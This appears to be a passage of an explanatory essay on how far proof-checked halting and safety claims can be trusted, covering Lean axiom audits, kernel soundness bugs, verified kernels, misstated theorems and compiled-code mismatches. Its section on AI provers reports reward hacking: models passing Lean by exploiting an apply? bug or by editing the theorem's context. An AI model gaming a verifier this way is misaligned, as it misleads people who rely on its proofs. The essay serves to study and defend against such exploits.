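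This gives a correct upper limit, but often one much higher than necessary. Kevin Buzzard recalls that an earlier counting program found five universes in a proof of a statement about the empty set. Even Lean's definition of a group involves a function into a universe, although ZFC handles groups without any inaccessible cardinals.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how large the difference can be. Buzzard says that Andrew Wiles' original proof used no inaccessible cardinals, and Colin McLarty has shown that much less than ZFC is enough. Many logicians suspect that PA can prove the theorem, but a Lean proof still uses Lean's universes.

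A better tool would replace universes with smaller sets that ZFC proves to exist. These sets lack some of the properties of real universes, so the tool would have to check that the proof never uses the missing ones. Carneiro considers this an open research question. Hanson suggests first using forcing or constructible sets to obtain a universe of sets in which such substitutes work better, without changing the truth of the original statement. He is not very hopeful about using this in practice.

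If ZFC is consistent, no program can decide for every Lean theorem whether ZFC also proves it. Consider the sentence "ZFC is consistent, or program e halts". Lean proves it for every e, because Lean proves that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves it exactly when ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" proves that e halts. Under the same assumption, no program can decide for every e whether this theory proves that e halts.

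It is easier to choose a weaker theory before looking for the proof. An engineer can ask an AI prover for a termination proof in HOL Light, or for a derivation in PA that Lean then checks as a list of steps. In the second case, other software can also check the derivation, so the engineer has to trust only that PA is Σ1-sound and that the checking was correct.

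## How can a false halting claim get past a proof checker?

A false halting claim can get past a proof checker if someone has added a false axiom or the checker has a bug. Some false axioms make halting claims unreliable but leave safety claims reliable, because they never lead to a contradiction. A bug can do more damage if it lets the checker accept a proof of a contradiction, because the checker will then accept a proof of anything, including that an unsafe program is safe.

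### Adding a false axiom to Lean

In Lean, False is a standard contradictory statement. Let Q be a program that searches for a proof of False from Lean's rules and its three standard axioms, and halts if it finds one. If Lean's logic is consistent, Q runs forever.

Any user can add an axiom to a Lean file in one line. In the file below, `haltsBy Q s` means that Q has stopped by step s.

```
axiom search_ends : ∃ s, haltsBy Q s
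theorem Q_halts : ∃ s, haltsBy Q s := search_ends
```

The kernel correctly accepts this theorem because it follows from the axiom. Like the false axiom in PA′, which adds "PA is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA), the new axiom creates no contradiction unless Lean's logic already contains one, so searching for a contradiction won't expose it. Adding "PA is inconsistent" to Lean instead would make False provable, because Lean proves that PA is consistent.

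An axiom audit exposes the problem in seconds. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. For Q_halts, the list includes search_ends, which is not one of Lean's three standard axioms (propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice). The audit doesn't show whether an axiom is true, and a reader may not be able to tell either, so the safe policy is to reject any theorem that depends on an unfamiliar axiom unless someone can justify that axiom separately.

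The audit also misses assumptions in the theorem's statement. A proof of "If Q halts, then this other program halts" needs no extra axiom, so the reader has to check the statement as well.

### An accepted function that loops forever

The false axiom can also affect programs written in Lean itself. This function looks for the step at which Q stops:

```
def find (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if haltsBy Q n then n else find (n + 1)
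```

Since find calls itself, Lean requires a proof that the calls end. The proof uses the axiom search_ends, which gives a number s such that Q has stopped by step s. If Q has not stopped by step n, then n is less than s, so the measure s − n decreases with every call. Lean accepts the definition because of this proof.

The compiler then discards the proof and the measure, because running the function doesn't require them. The compiled program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. Mathlib's Nat.find behaves the same way if its proof that a suitable number exists comes from a false axiom.

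Lean ran the termination check on find, but the check relied on a false axiom. The definition therefore lacks the "partial" marking, which would show that Lean had skipped the check. A buyer of AI-written Lean code should therefore run the axiom audit on the functions too. For find, the audit lists search_ends because the definition contains the termination proof.

### Axioms that turn up in practice

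Nobody is likely to slip "Q halts" into a real project. More ordinary axioms cause trouble, and most of them are cruder.

The most common axiom that can let a false halting claim past Lean is sorryAx. A user who hasn't finished a proof can write "sorry" in the gap, and Lean fills it with this axiom, which proves any statement. Lean normally prints a warning, but it is easy to miss in a project with thousands of files.

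A false halting claim can also get through with native_decide, a command that proves a checkable statement by compiling a test and running it. The command is attractive for halting claims because compiled code can run a program for a billion steps far faster than the kernel can. But the theorem depends on an axiom that the compiled code gave the right answer, so the user has to trust the whole compiler. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) that bugs in compiled code have led to proofs of False this way.

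Auditors checked five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score AI provers, along with several variants. Their software found almost 400 defects that it could confirm mechanically, including unsound axioms. If a problem file contains an axiom stating the answer, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing it. The auditors recommend checking the axiom list of every proof and using the tool comparator, which allows only a short list of axioms and rejects native_decide.

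### When a kernel accepts a proof of False

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as a kernel bug that allows false statements to be proved. Anyone who can exploit one can get the kernel to certify False. Any statement follows from False, so they can also get it to certify that Q halts, that Q never halts, and that an elevator never opens its doors between floors.

Such a bug doesn't make Lean's logic inconsistent, but the effect is the same for someone who sees only the verdict. An axiom audit may show nothing unusual, because a bogus proof doesn't need a new axiom.

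The best-known case began on July 25, 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan cut the file down to a small proof of False and reported the bug. By then it was clear that the file had nothing to do with Collatz. The developers had a fix ready one hour after the report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). New versions of Lean followed.

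The bug concerned nested types, data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel turns such a definition into simpler ones before checking it. In some unusual cases, this step dropped part of the original definition, so the kernel never checked that part. Ordinary Lean users could not have triggered the bug by accident, because the software that prepares their definitions for the kernel makes the missing check. But a Lean file can also contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file and can pass a definition directly to the kernel.

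Nanoda did check the part of the proof that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in another of its checks let that part through. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, but the Collatz proof had been checked with a week-old version of nanoda that lacked the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

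The error was also easier to catch because a disproof of Collatz would be sensational, so experts examined the file in detail within days. If the same trick had been used to prove that some obscure scheduling program halts, I doubt anyone would have looked.

### More bugs, found by AI systems

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. Three days before Kumar published his file, Lean 4.32.1 had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious metaprogram could exploit the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator was not affected.

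After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found further programming mistakes, which the developers fixed. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness issues that OpenAI had found by adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent used one of them to construct two different proofs of False.

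Bugs outside the kernel can mislead users too. The invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as checked exploited a fault in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text. Trail of Bits found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4's developers added fast arithmetic with large numbers, nested types and other features to the kernel, and these additions introduced bugs.

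### Is a second checker worth having?

Paulson took the Collatz case as evidence against Lean's approach of storing each proof as a large object so that other programs can recheck it. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. He wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

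The alternative he favors dates from the 1970s. In systems such as HOL Light and HOL4, the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store proofs. Their kernels are also much simpler because, as in Isabelle, nested types and recursive functions are handled outside them.

De Moura drew a different lesson two days later, noting that fooling both checkers had taken two separate bugs and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Nanoda also caught every mistake Selsam found. De Moura rejects the suggestion to restrict metaprogramming in Lean, because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with its memory. A kernel can check stored proofs in a separate process, out of reach of the code that produced them.

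Selsam's bugs weaken Paulson's claim about the record but don't quite refute it. They show that nanoda can reject bad proofs that Lean's kernel accepts. However, people were deliberately looking for such proofs, and no one had come to believe a false theorem. Paulson seems to be right about the size of kernels. Carneiro's history of Lean fits Paulson's argument, and Lean's developers have since begun to simplify their kernel.

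A second checker helps only if its mistakes differ from the first's. Lean4lean, a checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same nested-type bug as the official kernel because he had carried over that part of the design.

### Do AI provers exploit bugs without being asked?

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the Collatz fix, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He has seen only publicity stunts, in which someone made an agent look sneaky.

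The 2025 prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a partial counterexample. During training, the model received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 for any other. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that the 7-billion-parameter version solved 13 university competition problems that the 671-billion-parameter version could not, and presented this as an unexpected discovery of new skills.

The tests ran on Lean 4.9.0, which had a bug in `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a useful theorem. The command sometimes left a gap in the proof while Lean reported success without a warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three of the claimed proofs that relied on this bug, two of them by the small model on the competition problems. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), a second version of DeepSeek's report corrected the results.

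The habit continued after the correction. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) used the small model with the old version of Lean and got a proof that looks like a normal induction. At the hard step, the proof tries several methods and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. It compiled, but an axiom check showed that it depended on `sorryAx`.

A prover can also exploit the software around Lean. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model whose success rate jumped around step 80 of training. The model had learned to cheat by editing the context of the theorem it was supposed to prove, which the checking software allowed. On 1,024 training problems, 97.9% of its proofs passed Lean's basic check, but only 27.9% passed when the researchers also checked for cheating. After they fixed the reward and resumed training from step 80, 48.7% passed the full set of checks.

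None of these models attacked the kernel, and nothing suggests that they meant to deceive anyone. Breitner's remark still holds for agents that go looking for kernel bugs on their own. But training can reward a model for exploiting a bug it stumbles on, whether or not it intends to deceive, and the person relying on the proof is misled either way. AI systems can now find kernel bugs when asked, so it would be unwise to assume that they won't do so without being asked.

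### Kernels with a correctness proof

In October 2026, Lean began shipping with four additional kernels. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all of them on a project. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes what each one adds.

The most important is con-leche, which Claude models wrote and proved correct under Breitner's close supervision. Breitner had first tried a checker that would justify every step in set theory as it went along. It handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow. Con-leche needs no such justification for each proof, because a single theorem covers everything it will ever accept:

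- The theorem states that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model False is the empty set, so con-leche never accepts a proof of it.
- The theorem assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent.
- Lean's official kernel checked the proof of the theorem, so the user also relies on that kernel at least once.

This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz case without slowing the checker. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

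Con-leche's theorem gives as strong a guarantee as one could want for safety claims. For halting claims, it implies only that an accepted claim is true in some model. If the set theory is merely consistent, the program might stop in that model only after a nonstandard number of steps, so the user still has to assume that the set theory is Σ1-sound. Axiom audits are still necessary for the same reason. If Lean's logic is consistent, it also has a model in which Q halts.

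A correct checking program can still go wrong when it runs. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that trust in Lean has no firm basis, because the user must also trust the compiler, the operating system and even the way the AI model turns text into tokens. Tokenization doesn't belong on that list, because a checker examines the finished proof, however the model produced it. The compiler and the runtime, which is the software that supports a running program, are a real concern. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a memory bug in Lean's runtime.

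Con-ron defends against such faults. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved in Lean that the translation follows con-leche's checking method. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a bogus proof accepted by one program would probably be rejected by the other. The paranoid mode also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of continuing with a wrong answer.

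The other two kernels are nanoda and lean4lean. Carneiro has been working for years on a correctness proof for lean4lean, and the work had already uncovered one soundness bug in Lean's kernel before the Collatz case. The proof did not yet cover the types involved in that case, and de Moura thinks completing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug. In October he expected the whole proof within months. In December Breitner mentioned rumors that AI had finished the underlying theory, but nobody had published it.

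### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave these tools a serious test. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the checks with the help of Claude Code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the results as they stood on the evening of November 20:

| Check | What it can expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
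| Compile all 175,187 modules with Lean 4.33.1 | missing or broken proofs | no errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | added axioms, unfinished proofs | only the three standard axioms |
| Compare 8,700 library files with the official copies | altered definitions | identical |
| Run every module through Lean's kernel again | statements that bypassed the kernel | no rejections |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | bugs in Lean's kernel | accepted in 28 minutes |
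| Run con-leche on the exported proof | programming mistakes in other kernels | accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Compare the theorems with a separate statement of the goals | a changed goal | all five match |
| Run lean4lean on every module | faults in Lean's C++ code | all passed |
| Run con-ron | faults in Lean's compiler | no verdict |
| Run Lean's kernel on the exported proof | faults in the original files | still running |

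The proof was written for Lean 4.33.1, which predates the soundness fixes in 4.34.0, so acceptance by that version alone would have been rather weak evidence. The verdicts of nanoda and con-leche are stronger evidence because each program checked the entire exported proof, about 62 gigabytes, and neither shares code with Lean's kernel.

Five of the modules exceeded lean4lean's step limit at first but passed when Sutherland raised it. Con-ron produced no result because its released version did not support one of the type definitions in the proof. The released version of con-leche had the same limitation, so Sutherland used a newer one. The missing con-ron result left a small gap in the defense against compiler faults, which nanoda partly fills because it is also written in Rust.

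Few AI-written proofs get close scrutiny. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) pointed out that nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

Large proofs are also becoming harder to recheck. Repeating Sutherland's main check takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, about three times as many as the Riemann proof, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura says that the current method, exporting a whole project and rechecking it from the beginning, will not work at that scale. His team is working on checkers that recheck only the parts that have changed.

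## Does the theorem describe the program that actually runs?

The theorem does not necessarily describe the program that runs. Even if the theory is Σ1-sound and the kernel checks the proof correctly, a halting theorem is about a mathematical object that someone defined in a proof assistant. The definition may not capture what the user wanted, and the compiled program may not follow the definition. The machine can also run out of memory or wait forever for a reply.

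### Statements that don't mean what they should

In Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because a statement only has to make sense, but no proof of it would compile.

A proof is therefore some evidence that the statement is right, and sometimes the best available. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

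This kind of evidence doesn't help when the misstatement makes the theorem easier, because an easier theorem is more likely to be proved. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard also notes that OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems.

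### Halting because of a step limit

Suppose an engineer asks an AI prover for a Lean function that counts how many steps the halving-and-tripling program takes to reach 1, with a proof that the function halts on every input. For the obvious function, that proof would settle the Collatz conjecture. But the prover can deliver this instead:

```
def steps : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0, _ => 0
  | limit + 1, n =>
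      if n ≤ 1 then 0
      else if n % 2 = 0 then 1 + steps limit (n / 2)
      else 1 + steps limit (3 * n + 1)

def collatzSteps (n : Nat) : Nat := steps 100 n
```

Every call lowers the limit by 1, so Lean accepts the recursion without further proof. Starting from 6, the function correctly returns 8. Starting from 27, it returns 100 instead of 111, because it stops after 100 steps, when the sequence has only reached 53.

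The function collatzSteps does halt on every input, and proving this takes hardly any arithmetic. Every kernel accepts the proof, and an axiom audit finds nothing unusual. The engineer's mistake was to ask only for termination. A correctness theorem would have to state that n becomes 1 after collatzSteps(n) applications of the rule, which is false for n = 27. A step limit is fine if the function returns "no answer" on reaching it, because users can then tell that it hit the limit.

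### A running time of zero

Asking for a time bound is usually good practice, but the bound can be worthless if the running time is badly defined. A Lean function has to return something for every input, so the library often uses a default value when there is no natural answer. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) discusses one such function, sInf, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty.

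In one example, a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation is x + y = n, every n has a solution, so the number doesn't exist. If an AI system translates the definition with sInf, the number is defined as 0, and Lean accepts theorems about that value.

The same default can hide the fact that a program never halts. Suppose an AI prover uses sInf to define a program's running time as the smallest step s by which the program has stopped. For P, the program that searches Peano arithmetic for a contradiction, there is no such s, so its running time is 0. Lean can then prove that "the running time of P is at most 10", because it can prove that P never halts. The engineer should ask for "there is an s ≤ 10 such that P has stopped by step s", which is false.

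Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can decide in general whether a number defined like the one in the textbook exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. They conclude that no AI system can always tell when a faithful translation is possible. I find this less worrying than the examples, because an AI system that can't tell whether the number exists can state as an assumption that it does and let the reader decide whether to accept it.

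### The explanation that comes with the proof

AI systems often supply a written argument alongside the Lean code, but Lean's kernel checks only the code. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it wrote a correct proof instead, which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

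They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also replaces the paper's bound on the effect of pressure with a different inequality, proved by a different argument.

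None of this casts doubt on the main theorem, which Lean checked, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI describes the code as "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers, which doesn't imply that the code translates every argument. But someone who reads in an AI-written report that a program halts within 10n² steps should look for that bound in the Lean theorem, because the code may prove only a bound of 10n³.

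A faithful translation can still miss the purpose of the original. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar Navier-Stokes prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

### Who checks the statement?

*Asking the Right Question*, an essay from April 2026, responds to these worries by arguing that people have to read only the statement, not the proof, and that checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. It concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

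This is convincing for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line, but less so for a statement with thousands of lines of definitions. Leaving the check to AI systems has also gone badly at least once. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the group at Meta that had AI formalize 26 textbooks checked the translations mainly with other AI systems. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, then looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and concluded that none of the formalized statements was accurate. Another Lean user, Brian Nugent, found that in the algebraic geometry book, the AI had proved only what was already in Mathlib.

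*Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests how well AI systems write Lean statements, uses three AI models as judges, but human reviewers also audit a share of the scores. For a program, the user can add two easy tests, either of which would have exposed the step limit. They can ask for proofs that the function returns 8 for 6 and 111 for 27, or check that a deliberately broken program fails the specification.

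### When the compiled code differs from the definition

A theorem about a Lean function describes its logical definition, but the computer runs compiled code. Lean normally generates this code from the definition, but it also lets programmers substitute other code to make programs faster. The `extern` attribute substitutes a routine written outside Lean, often in C, and `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function. Lean does not check that the substitute gives the same results as the definition.

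Practical programs need such substitutes. In Lean's logic, a string is a sequence of characters, but a running program stores it as an array of bytes, according to Lean's manual. The function that fetches a single byte from a string is therefore an external routine, according to Lean's library documentation.

A substitute can also make a halting function run forever:

```
partial def loop (n : Nat) : Nat := loop (n + 1)

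@[implemented_by loop]
def answer (n : Nat) : Nat := 0
```

In the logic, `answer` always returns 0, and Lean can prove this without any axioms. But a compiled program that calls `answer` runs `loop`, which never returns. Lean allows `loop` because it is marked `partial`. A buyer therefore has to check everything the program uses for `partial`, `implemented_by` and `extern`, not just the function they asked for.

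NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy*, for a project called L4YAML, bans "partial" functions and any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It concludes that the project's guarantees are as strong as Lean's kernel. This is right for the functions as defined in Lean's logic, but the compiled program also depends on the compiler and on the substituted routines in Lean's library.

### The string-slicing fault

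The bug that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 was in one of those routines, the compiled version of `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, which cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, far past the end of the string, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled routine returned the whole original string.

The command native_decide, which relies on compiled code, turned this mismatch into a contradiction. Lean's ordinary evaluation proved that the piece was empty, while native_decide proved that it was the text "a truly marvelous proof". Together these imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, from which Lean could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

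An axiom audit exposes the bogus proof by listing the extra axiom that native_decide adds. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch five days after it.

Avoiding native_decide protects the theorems but not the running program. For example, a loop might take one byte at a time from successive positions in a string and stop when it gets an empty piece. If it starts at one of those enormous positions, Lean can correctly prove that it stops at once. With the faulty routine, the compiled loop would have received the whole string every time and kept going. No audit of the halting proof would have caught this, because the proof is valid.

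In May 2025 Jason Rute posted an example of another mismatch to the Lean community forum (2025). It uses a function that reads a counter of how much work Lean has done. In the logic, the function gives equal results for equal inputs, but when compiled, two calls with equal inputs returned different numbers because they read the counter at different moments.

A verified compiler would remove much of this risk, but Lean's compiler isn't verified. A verified compiler has a correctness theorem that covers every program it compiles, so the user doesn't have to compare each compiled program with its definition.

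### Finite numbers and finite memory

Even correctly compiled code can fail to halt if the proof uses ordinary whole numbers and the machine doesn't. This loop counts up to n:

```
while i ≤ n:
    i = i + 1
```

A loop that adds 1 to i while i ≤ n always halts over the natural numbers, because n + 1 − i falls in every round. But if the machine stores i in eight bits, the largest value is 255, and adding 1 to it gives 0. With n = 255, the loop runs forever. An attempt to prove termination using eight-bit numbers would fail and reveal the problem.

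The binary search loop has a related weakness, because lo + hi can be too large for a machine integer even when lo and hi both fit in one. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search in Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years.

Lean avoids overflow for natural numbers by giving them as much memory as they need, but memory can run out. A December 2025 discussion in the Lean community (2025) concerned fast array functions that rely on an array's length fitting into one machine word. One user observed that this is a documented guarantee that Lean can't prove. The guarantee is false in Lean's logic, where an array of 2⁶⁴ zeros exists. One can prove only that a fast function matches its definition on small enough arrays.

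Programs can also run out of stack, the memory that keeps track of unfinished function calls. If each call takes 100 bytes and the stack has 8 megabytes, a function that calls itself once for each item in a list fails after about 80,000 items, even though its termination proof may cover lists of any length. Similarly, Buzzard's computer quickly ran out of memory when running a proof checker on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could compile the proof only when Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

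Finite memory makes halting simpler in one sense. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and no outside input has about 2^137,000,000,000 possible states, so a run with more steps than that must repeat a state and so runs forever. "This program halts on this computer" therefore means that it halts within that many steps, though this bound is far too large to be useful.

### Interruptions and missing replies

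A proof that limits the number of steps a program takes doesn't by itself limit how long the program takes to run. The operating system can suspend a program to let others run, or shut it down. A program that provably stops within 200 steps can take an hour if the system suspends it for an hour. Engineers who need an answer by a deadline have to include the scheduler in the proof or reserve a processor for the program.

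Hardware also fails. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory and put the program into a state the proof doesn't cover. Error-correcting memory repairs most of these faults. Engineers also use watchdog timers, separate circuits that restart a machine if it stops sending regular signals. These measures make failure less likely, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee that the hardware will work correctly.

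A program may also wait for input that never arrives. A Lean function that reads one line from the keyboard passes the termination check because it contains no recursion, but it waits forever if nobody types anything. Proving that such a program halts requires assuming that the input arrives or limiting how long the program waits.

This matters for the proposed kill-switch for AI hardware. A proof that the hardware stops after it receives the signal doesn't help if someone blocks the signal. The reverse design lets the hardware run only while it keeps receiving permission, and stops it if none arrives for a minute, so blocking the signal causes a shutdown. The proof still assumes that the clock works and that nobody can forge the permission.

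### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof about an AI system that acts in the physical world needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. If the model assumes that braking slows a delivery robot by 6 meters per second every second, a robot moving at 2 meters per second provably stops within 2²/(2 · 6) meters, or about 33 centimeters. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow it by only 2 meters per second every second, and it would need a meter to stop. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about braking would be false on that floor.

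Critics see this as the main obstacle to guaranteed-safe AI. Writing down what the system should avoid is also hard. For example, "the robot never hits a person" requires a way to recognize people, so in practice the theorem would probably cover only what the camera software labels as a person.

Proponents answer that the model doesn't have to be exact. The framework by Dalrymple and colleagues requires a world model to represent uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. The robot's model could allow any braking rate from 2 to 8, and the proof would then have to cover the worst case. If the model includes everything that can really happen, whatever is true of all its possibilities is true in reality. This works for halting claims as well as safety claims. But a more cautious model makes claims harder to prove. For example, if the model allows the network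 to stay down forever, one can't prove that every request eventually gets a reply.

Proponents also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup when observations disagree with the model. The robot could measure its braking and slow down when the floor gets slippery. This helps with gradual changes, but it is much less useful if the first sign of ice is that the robot fails to stop, or if the model leaves out something that no sensor measures.

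The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can justify the assumption that the real world behaves as the model allows. A proof checker can't settle that, but engineers can test a robot's brakes on many floors and get good evidence. Such evidence is harder to get for the proposed DNA synthesizers, because a machine may provably reject every sequence on a list of pathogens, yet a buyer could order harmless-looking fragments and join them elsewhere. For an AI system that gives political advice to millions of people, nobody has a model from which a useful proof could start. Safeguarded AI's decision to begin with cybersecurity looks sensible because software is much easier to describe exactly than people are.

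## Can an AI prover certify its own Σ1-soundness?

An AI prover that works in a consistent theory T containing ordinary arithmetic cannot certify that T is Σ1-sound, because T cannot prove it. A correct proof in T that T is Σ1-sound would show that T is inconsistent. A stronger theory can prove that T is Σ1-sound, but then the reader has to trust the stronger theory.

### Soundness as a sentence of arithmetic

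As a reflection principle, the Σ1-soundness of T is a single sentence about programs and proofs:

For all e, n and p, if p is a proof in T that program e halts on input n, then e halts on n within s steps for some number s.

This is a Π2 sentence, because it has the form "for all e, n and p there is an s". *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives the equivalent principle for all Σ1 sentences.

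For safety claims, the corresponding principle is equivalent to the consistency of T. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) reports that even Buss's weak system S¹₂ can prove an equivalence of this kind. So asserting that T is consistent commits one to the truth of its safety theorems, and asserting that it is Σ1-sound also commits one to the truth of its halting theorems.

If T proved its own Σ1-soundness, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Another proof uses a computable function M that eventually exceeds the running time of every program that T proves to halt on every input. If T proved its own Σ1-soundness, it would prove that the program for M halts on every input, which is impossible. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) describes a derivation of this type.

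### Löb's theorem

Perhaps T could at least vouch for itself about one program, by proving "if T proves that e halts, then e halts". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this doesn't help. For any sentence A, T proves "if T proves A, then A" only if T already proves A. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that one can read Löb's theorem as Gödel's second theorem applied to T plus "not A":

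1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A".
2. Then T plus "not A" proves that T does not prove A.
3. T fails to prove A exactly when T plus "not A" is consistent. So T plus "not A" proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T plus "not A" is inconsistent.
5. Therefore T proves A.

When A is "e halts", T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only if it already proves that e halts, and proving this conditional is no evidence that e halts. For example, PA′ proves "if PA′ proves that P halts, then P halts" because it proves that P halts.

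Löb's theorem also implies that a program that searches for a proof that it halts will find one. Let H be a program that searches for a proof in T that H halts, and halts if it finds one. T proves "if T proves that H halts, then H halts", because the search would find the proof. By Löb's theorem, T proves that H halts, so the search succeeds and H halts. In contrast, the program GÖDEL, which searches for a proof that it *never* halts, runs forever.

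Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that may act only on sentences it has proved. The machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can verify that the theory proves A, but it can't conclude A from that. It has to go through the proof line by line, even though it can predict the result. In practice, AI provers avoid this problem by giving the proof to a kernel to check.

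### Why adding consistency is not enough

T plus the axiom "T is consistent" is stronger than T, but if T is Σ1-sound, the extended theory still can't prove it:

1. Suppose T is Σ1-sound. Then T is consistent.
2. If T plus "T is consistent" led to a contradiction, T would prove "T is inconsistent". That is a Σ1 sentence, so it would be true, which contradicts step 1.
3. So if T is Σ1-sound, then T plus "T is consistent" is a consistent theory.

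T can carry out this argument, so if the extended theory proved that T is Σ1-sound, it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the extended theory would then be inconsistent, contrary to step 3.

Even adding all the true safety claims (Π1 sentences) to a Σ1-sound theory T doesn't let it prove that T is Σ1-sound. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so it would need only finitely many of these claims, which can be joined into one true Π1 sentence S. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, note that elementary arithmetic can prove Boolos' criterion, that a theory is Σ1-sound exactly when it is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. So if T plus S proved that T is Σ1-sound, it would also prove that T is consistent with S, which is its own consistency. It can't prove this, because T plus S is consistent.

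A Σ1-sound theory can also prove that it is not Σ1-sound. Let U be Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the false axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound". By the argument just given, U is consistent with every true Π1 sentence, so U is Σ1-sound and every halting claim it proves is true. But U proves that U is not Σ1-sound, so adding the true statement "U is Σ1-sound" to U makes it inconsistent.

### Climbing to stronger theories

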